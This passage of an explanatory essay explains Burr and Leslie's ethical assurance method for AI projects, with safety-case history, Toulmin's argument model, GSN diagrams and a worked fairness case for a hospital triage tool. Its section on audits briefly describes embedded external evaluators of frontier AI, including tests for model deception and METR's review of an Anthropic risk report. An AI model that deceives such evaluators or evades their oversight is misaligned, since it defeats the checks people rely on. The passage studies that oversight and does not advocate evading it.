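# Ethical assurance for AI projects: what it is meant to achieve and where it falls short

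## What is an assurance case, and why was it extended to ethics?

Ethical assurance is a way of running an artificial intelligence (AI) project so that people outside it can check its ethical claims. The project team works out its obligations to the people its system will affect, acts on those obligations, and presents a structured argument, with evidence, for what it claims to have achieved. The main formulation comes from *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021), a paper by two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They adapted the method from the safety case, in which the operator of a nuclear plant, an oil platform or a railway argues that the installation is safe enough to run.

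### Assurance and the assurance case

In engineering, assurance means giving another party justified confidence in a claim about a system. A hospital or regulator cannot inspect a manufacturer's private reasons for trusting its product, so an assurance case sets them out as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a stated property in a stated setting. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) adds that everyone concerned with the case should be able to follow the argument and see how the evidence bears on it. When the stated property is acceptable safety, engineers call the assurance case a safety case.

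Kelly (2003) points out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that nobody can attain absolute safety, so the argument has to show that a system is "acceptably" safe, meaning safe enough against some agreed notion of tolerable risk. Kelly adds that nobody can argue that something is safe without a context, even an ordinary house brick.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The makers want to claim, "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use." They must define each term before anyone can test the claim. "Infusion pump" means the device in the design document, as the factory ships it to wholesalers. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably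 practicable, a British regulatory standard that takes the cost of further precautions into account. The makers' hazard log lists three dangers: blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. They argue that the pump is adequately safe because they have dealt with all three, and they will need evidence for each.

Hawkins then points out that the log has no entry for allergic reactions, although experience with earlier pumps has shown that some patients react to the materials. Even if the makers handled the other three hazards well, their conclusion no longer follows, because their claim about "every hazard" covered only the hazards they had thought of. They have to add the missing one and give some reason to believe that they compiled the log soundly.

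Test results alone would not have exposed that weakness. Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and found that many contained hundreds of pages of technical analysis but very little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument.

### Toulmin's model of argument

The idea that an argument should state explicitly how its evidence supports its conclusion owes much to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin and his 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*. Toulmin was arguing with other philosophers and did not have engineers in mind. He believed that philosophers had come to treat formal deduction as the model for all good reasoning, even though most arguments people actually make do not fit it.

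Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, retells the best-known example from Toulmin's book. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject, and their evidence, or datum, is that Harry was born in Bermuda. To get from the datum to the claim, they need a rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin called such a rule a warrant. The reason to accept the warrant is its backing, which in this example is the nationality statutes.

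Because the warrant holds only "generally", the speaker can conclude only that Harry is *presumably* British. His parents might both have been foreign nationals, or he might since have become an American. Toulmin called the "presumably" a qualifier and the exceptions rebuttals. Such an argument is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept on present evidence but new evidence or objections can overturn it.

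Most safety arguments are also of this kind, as Hawkins notes. For the insulin pump, the data might be laboratory tests on a sample of pumps, and the warrant might be that pumps from the same production line generally behave alike. A change of supplier halfway through the year would be a rebuttal. Toulmin liked to compare logic with jurisprudence, and the comparison suits safety cases well because an operator presents a case, a regulator challenges it, and later facts can reopen the decision.

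### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

British regulators came to safety cases by a more practical route. Many older safety laws prescribed particular precautions. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) quotes a 1965 regulation that forbade using a power press after anyone had set its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Other laws only set a goal. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to fence dangerous machinery securely but left them to work out which parts to fence and how. Safety cases suit goal-setting laws because an operator who chooses the precautions has to explain why they are enough.

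Nuclear sites were early users of safety cases. Plants need a licence under a 1965 Act, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974 and an accident at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive. From 1984, British regulations required manufacturers to assess their major hazards in a written safety report. Wilkinson writes that offshore oil and gas had remained insulated from these developments.

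On 6 July 1988 an explosion and a series of fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented its report to Parliament on 12 November 1990. According to Wakeham's statement in Hansard (1990), the official record of debates, inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, some of which had led to successful prosecutions of the operator, Occidental. But Cullen found too little scrutiny of how Occidental managed safety as a whole. He made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should oblige operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The government accepted it and made the regulations in 1992. From the end of November 1995, no operator could lawfully run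 an installation on the UK continental shelf without a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator.

The early results looked good but are hard to interpret. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at an estimated cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, but the risk figures came from a limited number of the safety cases themselves. Researchers from Aberdeen University also surveyed 21 companies for HSE. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. This makes the effect of writing safety cases hard to separate from that of the disaster and the inquiry. Managers widely complained of bureaucracy.

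Wilkinson says the main benefit of a case comes from preparing it, more than from the finished document. While writing the case for a platform from the 1970s, one operator noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. Preparation can also go badly wrong, as it did for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. An official review condemned the Nimrod safety case after a 2006 accident.

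### The Goal Structuring Notation and Kelly's six steps

Safety cases were typically long prose reports in which the argument tended to get lost. Kelly reproduces a passage from a real one in which two sentences refer the reader to two other documents and still leave the point unclear. Worse, the people who had to agree on an argument could each understand it differently.

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York first tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly to the problem, as the university's *The Goal Structuring Notation* recounts. But their industrial partners, including Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace, needed to show reasoning at several levels of detail, from a single overall claim down to individual pieces of evidence. So the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with the hierarchies of goals that software engineers were starting to use to set out requirements. This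 produced the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing an assurance case as linked goals, strategies, context and evidence. Tim Kelly, who had joined York as a research student, supplied clear definitions and a method in 1998, and a group of users from industry and universities published a common standard in 2011. By 2013, the software supplier Adelard was reporting that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. York gathered that figure for a national research assessment in which wide uptake counted in its favour.

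A small argument from Hawkins, about whether a team has found all the threats to a system, shows what a GSN diagram contains:

- Goal: the team has identified all threats.
  - Strategy: argue from the structured brainstorm that the team held.
    - Sub-goal: keywords controlled the brainstorm. Evidence: the document that defines the keywords and explains how to interpret them.
    - Sub-goal: the threat register includes every threat. Evidence: the register.

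Hawkins gives this fragment no context note, but one would naturally go beside the top goal and state which version of the system the team examined and where it will operate. In the diagram, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and items of evidence are circles. Arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and context goes in a rounded box at the side.

Once the argument is in this form, a critic can see which part to challenge. A critic who finds a threat that is missing from the register disputes the goal itself, while one who objects that brainstorming is a poor way to find threats disputes the step leading to the goal (Toulmin's warrant) without showing that the goal is false. In the 2021 version of the standard, the Safety-Critical Systems Club added ways to diagram such challenges and the replies to them.

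Kelly's method for building a diagram has six steps. Applied to the insulin pump, they run as follows:

1. State the claim: the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
2. Define the basis of the claim, by fixing what "pump", "adequately safe" and "routine use" mean.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it, here to go through the hazards one at a time.
4. Define the basis of the strategy, by naming the log that lists those hazards.
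5. Carry out the strategy by writing a narrower claim for each hazard, and treat each of these as a new claim to define and support.
6. When a claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly, cite the evidence.

The steps put the claim first and the evidence last, which makes gaps visible early. Because this order also means that the author starts from the conclusion, Hawkins wants developers to treat the opening claim as a question to answer and to look for objections after every round.

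### The gap in AI ethics

*Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of more than 80 published AI ethics guides by mid-2019, most of which set out principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Very few systems existed for checking compliance, and the principles were too abstract to be much use to software designers. In the paper's survey of 54 AI practitioners, 91% thought ethical design very important, but only 13% had used ethical design specifications, and 28% said they would find them useful. The sample was small and recruited through social media and mailing lists, so these percentages can't be generalised to the profession. They are consistent, however, with what interviewees said about the confusing number of frameworks and the unclear principles.

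There were also practical tools. A datasheet records where a dataset came from and how its makers collected it. A model card reports what a model is for and how well it performs. Bias tests compare a model's results across groups of people. Burr and Leslie grant that each can be valuable, but call the collection a "disorganised toolbox". Suppose a model card reports different accuracy figures for men and women. The card doesn't establish whether that difference is acceptable in a hospital, or why the patients who get less accurate results should accept it. In Toulmin's terms, the project has data but has not yet stated a claim or a warrant.

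Burr and Leslie also objected that many of the proposed checks, such as audits, come from outside and after a team has already made the choices that matter. For instance, a project to predict which children are at risk has to choose something measurable to stand for "at risk", such as entry into care within six months of a social worker's visit. Burr and Leslie wanted the team and the people affected to discuss whether that choice is reasonable while they were still formulating the problem.

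Others had already seen that argument-based assurance could tie the tools together. Burr and Leslie acknowledge that Brundage and colleagues, whose 2020 catalogue of mechanisms they criticise, had recommended it in an appendix. Some researchers had also begun to write assurance cases for machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn patterns from data, but most of that work still aimed at safety or security. Ward and Habli, for example, had devised a template for arguing that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" in its context, meaning that the relevant people can understand its outputs. On Burr and Leslie's reading, interpretability mattered there because it helps to make a system safe to operate. But a patient might want an explanation for another reason, such as to give informed consent.

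Burr and Leslie make the same point with a power station, which can run safely and reliably and yet harm the environment through pollution. An assessor could count pollution as a safety matter, as a footnote in the paper partly concedes. They answer that people in an industry tend to understand "safety" by the technical and legal standards they must meet, and so overlook other harms. That seems right about people's habits, but the method itself never limited assurance cases to safety. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* includes an example of a top-level claim that a system is tolerably safe and also delivers sound environmental performance, and the GSN standard allows for arguments in any domain. Extending the method to ethics therefore required no new way of diagramming arguments, but it did require a way to decide which claims a project ought to make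 and who should have a say in them. Burr and Leslie see this preliminary reflection as the largest departure from ordinary assurance.

They define ethical assurance as a process that uses structured argument to give others reviewable assurance that the available evidence warrants a set of normative claims about a system's ethical properties. Normative claims are about what ought to be the case, for instance that a system treats applicants fairly. They added the word "reviewable", which their definition of ordinary argument-based assurance lacks, because they think a project is morally legitimate only if other people can actively question what its team asserts.

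The preprint of *Ethical assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2023) is dated 12 October 2021. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the article online in 2022 and included it in the 2023 volume. Porter and colleagues developed PRAISE, a reusable template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable overall. The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York later produced the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, an open-source tool for building assurance cases.

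## What is ethical assurance meant to achieve?

Burr and Leslie take most of their aims from the safety case. Building an ethical assurance case is meant to help a team reflect on its project and foresee more of the harm it might do, explain itself openly to outsiders, leave a record that others can use to hold it to account, and earn their trust. Burr and Leslie add legitimacy, which they think a project can gain only if affected people take part in it. Affected people are all those who benefit, bear risk or lose control because of the system, whether or not they use it. Burr and Leslie admit that nobody has settled how far real projects gain these benefits. It therefore helps to ask how the method could achieve each aim, and what evidence would show that it had.

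### The aims and their mechanisms

Burr and Leslie use the example of a hypothetical hospital tool that sorts incoming patients by their risk of getting worse, based on their symptoms and physiological measurements. Before designing it, the team goes through each stage of the project lifecycle, from planning to use, monitoring and withdrawal, and asks what could make the tool unfair. If the hospital serves an area where many people have poor working conditions, a model with no variable for such risks may misjudge the patients exposed to them. A team that notices this while planning can still change what data it collects, or decide not to build the tool.

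If this kind of reflection works, it is because the team has to write down what it will need to show before it commits to a design. The best sign of success would be a changed decision, such as using a different dataset or cancelling the project. If nobody on the team can name one, the case probably describes what they would have done anyway. Harm after release is a less reliable sign of failure, because some effects appear only in use, when developers may struggle to trace them to their source. This difficulty is known as Collingridge's dilemma, after the author of a 1980 book on the control of technology. But a harm that local patients could have predicted, had anyone asked them, would count heavily against the team.

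To communicate openly, Burr and Leslie use plain language and a simple diagram with fewer kinds of symbol than the Goal Structuring Notation, so that people without engineering training can follow the argument. The online tool described in the TEA Platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* also lets readers comment on a single claim or piece of evidence. One could test whether this works by giving the case to a few nurses and patients and asking what the team claims, on what evidence, and which step they find least convincing. If they can answer only that the hospital takes ethics seriously, the team has not communicated its argument. Even a clear case might reach very few people, because the platform lets the team decide who may view it or comment on it.

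Accountability requires a record and someone to answer for it. *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the UK's Department for Business and Trade, defines accountability as transparent processes with clear roles and duties, and recommends a single point of contact or owner for each project. An assurance case contributes by linking each claim to the evidence and decisions behind it. An outsider could test this by picking a decision that later hurt someone and trying to find out who made it, when, and why. A record reconstructed afterwards would fail this test, even if it were complete. Burr and Leslie warn that a team often cannot write out the full argument until it has both the claims and the evidence, and may then be tempted to make one fit the other.

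Trust is harder to assess. The Alan Turing Institute's *What is Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance?* gives the example of a buyer who returns a used car with a faulty engine and accepts the dealer's word that every car is thoroughly assessed. When the replacement has the same fault and the dealer has no evidence of the assessments, the buyer goes elsewhere. Yet a dealer with forged inspection reports might well have kept the customer. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2009 lecture on auditing (in *What makes a Good Auditor?*) that trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well, and that surveys of who trusts whom reveal little about who deserves it. Rising confidence in a hospital's tool would therefore not show that the tool deserved it. A better experiment would show readers two assurance cases, one with a serious gap in its evidence, and test whether they trust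 the sound one more. If an attractive diagram raised their confidence in both, the method would be producing trust without justification.

Legitimacy depends on who makes the choices. In the hospital example, the team might adjust its model until the outputs no longer correlate with a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. A test can confirm that the adjustment worked, but not that it reflects the right notion of fairness for these patients. To justify the choice, Burr and Leslie use a warrant stating that a representative group of affected people and experts chose the technique after deliberating together. They expect participants to trust the system more because they will recognise their own values in the case or at least understand the trade-offs.

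The last part of that seems optimistic. A patient can understand why a hospital accepted more errors for people like her and still reject the decision. An objection from participants that changed a goal, a definition or the decision to go ahead would be more persuasive evidence of legitimacy. If the team had settled all of these before the first meeting, participation could only have improved the project's reputation.

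### O'Neill on checking one another's claims

Burr and Leslie take their account of trust from O'Neill's 2002 BBC radio lectures. In the excerpts published as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she starts by observing that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, whereas someone who has proof doesn't need to trust. The practical problem is to place trust with good judgement, and she doubted that the remedies then in fashion, more transparency and more detailed accountability, were helping. Institutions were publishing more than ever, but much of it was unsorted information that readers could not assess. People who know that everything they write will become public may also massage the truth.

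O'Neill argued that people instead need to be able to trace a particular claim to its source and run some checks on it. In her words, "Well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance." Reading several newspapers that copy from one another is not a check. She recalled that Socrates declined to publish because written words reach people who cannot question their author, and that in ordinary life people learn whom to trust by talking, asking questions, and seeing how well a claim holds up.

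Burr and Leslie think publishing a finished argument is not enough, even if it is accurate, because the people affected must also be able to question it. If a hospital posts its argument online, for example, a patients' group should be able to ask why the test data came from a different city, and the team should reply with evidence or amend the claim. This makes the case a "living document". They give two reasons for this approach. New evidence may overturn the argument, and some affected people may legitimately dispute the ethical goal itself or the weight the team gave it. Correcting the facts would not answer that second kind of objection.

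O'Neill's standard also requires that people be able to understand what they are checking. In the 2009 lecture she described medical consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. The signature protects the doctor from liability but gives the patient no reason for trust. An assurance case with hundreds of boxes could have the same problem. Burr and Leslie propose presenting a case in layers, with a plain version for the public and sensitive or technical detail for those equipped to judge it. This is sensible, but O'Neill warned against a neat division into "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". The plain version would have to include the same claims and weaknesses as the technical one.

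Even then, most patients will never check a model's error rates themselves. They'll depend on somebody who can, and O'Neill accepted this. Her "intelligent accountability" requires people to account for their work to others who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and can judge it independently. That sounds a lot like an audit, and Burr and Leslie are much less enthusiastic about audits.

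### Do audits come too late?

Burr and Leslie think audits arrive "a moment too late" and from outside. They extend this complaint to documentation tools such as datasheets and model cards, even though the team itself usually fills these in, because a team can complete a form without changing its habits or priorities.

They are partly right about timing, because by the time an auditor examines a finished system, the team has already collected data and trained a model around its early choices. Some evaluators now make a similar complaint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to offer the embedded evaluation it recommends, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but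 the reasoning is plausible enough.

Apollo's remedy, however, is to bring outsiders in earlier. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators working inside an AI company can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and question employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has since begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo and two other organisations. One of these, Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks on site examining the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These arrangements show that an audit can begin before a product is finished,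 but they are new, and Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

An outsider can find problems that a reflective team cannot. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's written argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey summary counted one missing answer as a negative response. It also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and knew from its own earlier research that well-calibrated replies to such surveys are hard to get. It also pointed out a possibility Anthropic had missed, that AI might substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

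A careful colleague could have caught the miscounted answer. The missing possibility is harder to catch, because a team can reflect for a long time without thinking of something that none of its members is inclined to consider. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) likewise warns that auditors who work for the agency they examine may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams under review. A team's own reflection also cannot reassure a reader who suspects the team of hiding something. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that internal audits may be useful for improving a product, but outsiders do not regard them as credible and independent.

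Outside auditors can miss problems too, mostly because they see only what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable systems. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Access makes a real difference. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had supplied five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions. This exchange was close to the dialogue Burr and Leslie have in mind, but it took place between two expert organisations and did not include the people the system might harm.

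The criticism that audits come too late is a good reason not to rely on them alone, since a team can ask whether a tool should exist before there is anything to audit. Audits are still needed, because even an honest team can't see everything it has left out, and a dishonest team won't want to look.

### Impact assessments, audits, certificates and compliance

Burr and Leslie treat these checks as possible sources of evidence for a case. Each answers a narrower question than the case does, and in each the team still has a step to argue, as the hospital tool illustrates:

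| Check | What it provides | What it could support | What the team must still argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A forecast of who may gain or suffer, usually made early | The team looked for patients whom the tool might disadvantage | It acted on the findings, and the action worked |
| Audit | An examiner's comparison of a system or organisation with set criteria | In tests, error rates for each patient group stayed within a limit | The limit is fair, and the tests resemble this hospital |
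| Certificate | A body's statement that something met a standard on a given date | The supplier protects patient data to a recognised standard | The standard covers this use and still applies |

One document can support several claims. In Burr and Leslie's example, two claims about the project cite different sections of the same equality impact assessment. Burr and Leslie also suggest that regulators could require such assessments partly because they provide useful evidence, and that certification schemes could save smaller organisations some of the work.

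A piece of evidence can be weaker than its label suggests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, says an audit should have independent auditors, systematically follow a standard or certification, and evaluate risks at the level of the system. Most of the audits it covers had no external, independent auditor. Evidence can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state explicitly the conditions under which each finding is valid. A team that cites an audit should include those conditions in its assurance case and withdraw the evidence when they no longer hold.

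Burr and Leslie describe their method of ethical assurance as a scaffold that supports existing duties, such as data protection assessments, and insist that it is not a form of legal compliance. A hospital may lawfully use a tool that its patients have good reason to find unfair, and a persuasive ethical argument does not excuse breaking the law. A team may well use a checklist, but a checklist is not an assurance case, because the team still has to explain why the steps are right for its own system and whether they are enough. Arana, in *More than a checklist exercise*, a 2024 article for local government in London, grants that checklists keep people from missing steps in fields such as aviation, but warns that they can create a false sense of security.

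### Responsible conduct, present properties and future effects

An ethical assurance case can contain three different claims: that the team acted responsibly, that the system has some property now, and that its effects will be good. Minutes and dated records can support a claim about conduct. A claim about the present system, such as equal error rates across patient groups, requires measurements of a particular version in a particular setting. Whether the tool will make healthcare fairer depends on many other factors, including how doctors respond to its advice and how the patient population changes.

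An assurance case can easily slide from one promise to another, as Burr and Leslie's own example does. Their imaginary team claims to have consulted a panel of experts to assess the data and "ensure that the effect of bias has been minimised". Minutes of the meeting would prove that the consultation took place, but not how much bias is left. The top-level goal, which is the main claim of the case, also changes. In the first draft, the tool "helps advance" health equity, and in the improved version it "can help advance" it. Burr and Leslie present the revision as a way to specify the system and its setting. They do not discuss the added "can", which turns a claim about what the tool does into one about what it might do.

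None of the three promises guarantees the others. The Turing Institute's guide for the Department for Business and Trade accepts that mistakes are unavoidable and that AI will inevitably have some harmful effects, and makes it a key goal to show that people using AI do so considerately and with awareness of the risks. A team could keep that promise about its conduct and still end up with a bad system. Conversely, a conclusion can be true even if the case for it is weak. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based its judgment on evidence that had appeared since the model's release and found the evidence in the report itself inadequate.

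Good conduct gives some reason to expect a better system, since a team that consults widely and tests carefully should catch more of its errors, but it does not guarantee one. A team can promise only its own future behaviour. It can commit to monitoring the tool for the changes that Burr and Leslie expect as its data grow out of date, setting in advance the thresholds at which it will step in, and withdrawing the tool if it cannot fix the problem.

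## How is an ethical assurance case built?

Burr and Leslie explain how to build a case by following their imaginary hospital team from its first plans to the use of its triage tool on the wards. The tool estimates each incoming patient's risk of getting worse and advises the doctor or nurse. It is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and it learns from past patients' records and outcomes. Similar scoring systems, such as the Royal College of Physicians' National Early Warning Score, are already common in medicine and don't need machine learning.

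### Reflect, act and justify

The team repeats three activities throughout the project. It reflects on its ethical goals and on what must be true of the tool and the project to meet them. It acts to make those things true. Then it justifies its claims by gathering evidence of what it did into an argument. The team can return to an earlier activity at any point, for instance when it learns from a test that a goal was too vague.

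The team needs a list of stages so that it doesn't skip any. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, use a version of the project lifecycle with twelve stages, four each for design, development and deployment. The triage team might ask questions like these:

| Phase | Stage | A question for the triage team |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Project planning | Does the hospital need a machine-learning tool at all? |
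| | Problem formulation | What recorded event will stand for "deterioration"? |
| | Data extraction or procurement | Which records does the team need, and which should it leave alone? |
| | Data analysis | Which patients do the records miss? |
| Development | Preprocessing and feature engineering | How should the team fill in missing measurements? |
| | Model selection and training | Is a simpler model that staff can follow good enough? |
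| | Testing and validation | Does the tool work on patients from somewhere else? |
| | Documentation | Can nurses and patients understand what the team wrote about its limits? |
| Deployment | Implementation | Does the tool fit the way the ward already works? |
| | User training | When should a nurse overrule the tool? |
| | Use and monitoring | Who watches its performance, and do they have time? |
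| | Updating or withdrawal | How bad must the results get before the team steps in? |

Burr and Leslie draw the lifecycle as a spiral because the stages overlap, teams often have to return to earlier ones, and planning for the next system tends to begin when one ends.

Kaas and colleagues apply the list to a tool that predicts which people with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Its developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and kept the 20 measurements that appeared most often. They filled in missing values with the average from other patients. They chose model types already common in diabetes research and judged them by their software's default performance measures. Kaas and colleagues want the assurance case to give a reason for each choice, even though they see nothing obviously unfair in popular models or default measures.

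If poorer patients have had fewer tests, filling the gaps in their records with averages makes these patients look more typical than they are, and the tool may misjudge them. By the time anyone compares error rates, several stages later, the team may no longer think of filling the gaps as a decision it made.

The deployment stages raise questions about staff as well as patients. According to Kaas and colleagues, most research on fairness considers only the person the prediction is about. But doctors and nurses may also have a complaint if they have to teach themselves to use the tool, monitor it without extra time, or take the blame whenever they disagree with it and turn out to be wrong.

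### What "fair" means for this tool

Burr and Leslie reject "This decision support tool is fair" as a top-level goal because it only raises the question of which notion of fairness the team means. The principle of fairness alone doesn't determine the answer. They regard ethical principles as pro tanto reasons, which count in favour of an action but can be outweighed by others. They take this view mainly from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who treat principles as general guidelines that people still have to adapt to a particular task.

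Respect for autonomy, for example, requires different things of a chatbot that teaches children and one that helps to assess people with mental health disorders. A clinician may even have to restrict the freedom of someone who is severely ill, but can still provide care in a way that respects that person's autonomy. The triage team faces a smaller conflict of this sort, between fairness and privacy. Publishing a detailed breakdown of who is in its dataset would let outsiders see which groups are missing, but it could also identify someone in a small group. The team has to decide how much detail is right for this hospital.

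Burr and Leslie compare this kind of deliberation to the search for reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In this search, people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. A like-minded group could reach such a fit quickly and still be badly wrong, so Burr and Leslie add that the discussion must follow a fair procedure.

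The goal that Burr and Leslie eventually give their triage team specifies a system (the decision support tool), a setting (its use by professionals in formal healthcare) and a value (health equity). A context note adds detail to each. The note on the setting affects the rest of the case, since the team would have to explain the tool's advice very differently to consenting adults with cancer than in a mental health service whose patients can't make their own decisions. The team also wants patients to be able to give informed consent, so it makes explainability a sub-goal of fairness, although a team could relate the two in other ways.

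Burr and Leslie leave the definition of health equity to the context note. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, is a possible starting point. It describes health inequities as unfair and avoidable systematic differences in health between groups. That helps a little, but the definition still relies on the word "unfair". The triage team needs a claim that it could find to be false. It might say that the tool should be equally likely to warn staff about patients who are going to deteriorate, whether they come from a rich district or a poor one. People can then test the claim or object that it is the wrong standard.

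### Property claims and diagnostic access bias

The team next breaks the goal into property claims, which are narrower claims about the system or project that help support the goal. Kaas and colleagues start from the claim that their diabetes tool is fair, narrow it to the claim that the tool does not discriminate against patients, and then narrow that to marginalised groups of patients. As in Kelly's six steps, the team stops narrowing when evidence can support a claim directly.

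Burr and Leslie give diagnostic access bias as one example. People differ in how far they live from a clinic, when they can get there and what they can afford. As a result, some never enter a dataset, and others enter it with fewer or less accurate test results. The data may then understate or overstate how common a disease is, and patients from deprived areas may get worse treatment.

*AI Fairness in Practice* describes how this could happen with a tool much like the triage one. The model scores hospital patients from 0 to 20 for their risk of an emergency readmission within 30 days, and doctors use the score to decide who can safely go home. Poorer patients tend to have shorter medical records, because they find it harder to take time off work for appointments and receive fewer tests when they do attend. The model treats a long history of care as a sign of risk, so it gives higher scores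 to better-off patients who may be healthier, and doctors are more likely to send poorer patients home too soon. The team in the example had not compared the model's performance across groups before releasing it.

The triage team tries to avoid this by asking clinical experts and social care workers who know the site where the data came from to look for such bias. Since minutes of a consultation can't show how much bias is left, the team should make two claims. The first, about the project, is that a panel with local knowledge reviewed the data and the team acted on what it found. The second, about the system, is that the tool is no more likely to miss deterioration in patients who have had poor access to diagnosis than in other patients.

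The team also has to consider what the tool is learning to predict. *Annexe 5*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an example of a property claim for a fairness case: the target variable, or the measurable stand-in for it, does not reflect structural bias or discrimination. Suppose the triage team counts a patient as having deteriorated only if staff moved them to intensive care. If staff had been slow to move certain patients, the records would show those patients as having stayed well, and the tool would learn to repeat the delay.

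### A complete chain from evidence to goal

Suppose the panel finds that patients from a poorer district have fewer test results on file. The team obtains additional records from a clinic there, retrains the tool, and tests it on patients whom it has not seen before. From the bottom up, the argument runs like this:

1. **Evidence:** the minutes of the panel's meetings, and a report of the test.
2. **Evidential claim** (a sentence stating what the evidence shows): the retrained tool missed one in five of the patients who deteriorated, both in the poorer district and in the rest of the city.
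3. **Warrant:** the missed patients are the right thing to compare, because nurses will use the tool to decide whom to check first, and the test counted deterioration in a way that does not depend on a patient's earlier access to care.
4. **Property claim:** the tool is no more likely to miss deterioration in patients who have had poor access to diagnosis.
5. **Top-level goal:** the use of the tool by professionals in this hospital can help advance health equity.

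The warrant is easy to leave out because the people who wrote the case already believe it. Its second half is also easy to get wrong. If the hospital notices deterioration less often in poorer patients, the test will count some of the tool's misses as correct predictions, and the error rates will look equal because of the bias the team was testing for. The team could guard against this by also checking deaths and cardiac arrests on the ward, which staff are much less likely to overlook.

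The step from the property claim to the goal needs more support too. A tool could miss patients at the same rate in both groups and still fail to improve equity, perhaps because nurses respond to its warnings more slowly for some patients. So the team needs further property claims about training, monitoring and the ability of staff to question the tool's advice. Burr and Leslie say these claims support the goal jointly and that no single one is enough.

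A team may have trouble placing the warrant in the diagram. A draft of the *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform Standard* (2024) has five elements: goal, property claims, strategy, evidence and context. It attaches evidence directly to property claims and says that a strategy should contain nothing that affects the validity of the argument. The warrant therefore has no separate place, and the team would have to write it as another property claim or omit it. The ICO's guidance keeps "arguments" as a separate component between the claims and the evidence. Simplifying the notation is a good reason to cut most things, but Burr and Leslie call the warrant "absolutely crucial".

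### When measures of fairness conflict

Suppose the test covered two groups of 100 patients each. Group A comes from the poorer district, where people arrive sicker, and 40 of its patients deteriorated. Group B comes from the rest of the city, and 20 of its patients deteriorated. In each group, the tool correctly flagged 80% of the patients who deteriorated, which is 32 in A and 16 in B. It also wrongly flagged 10% of those who stayed well, which is 6 of the 60 in A and 8 of the 80 in B.

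*AI Fairness in Practice* lists several measures that a team might use to decide whether these results are fair. Four of them compare groups:

| Measure | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all patients whom the tool flags | 38% | 24% |
| True positive rate parity | Share of deteriorating patients whom it flags | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | The same share, and also the share of well patients whom it flags | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
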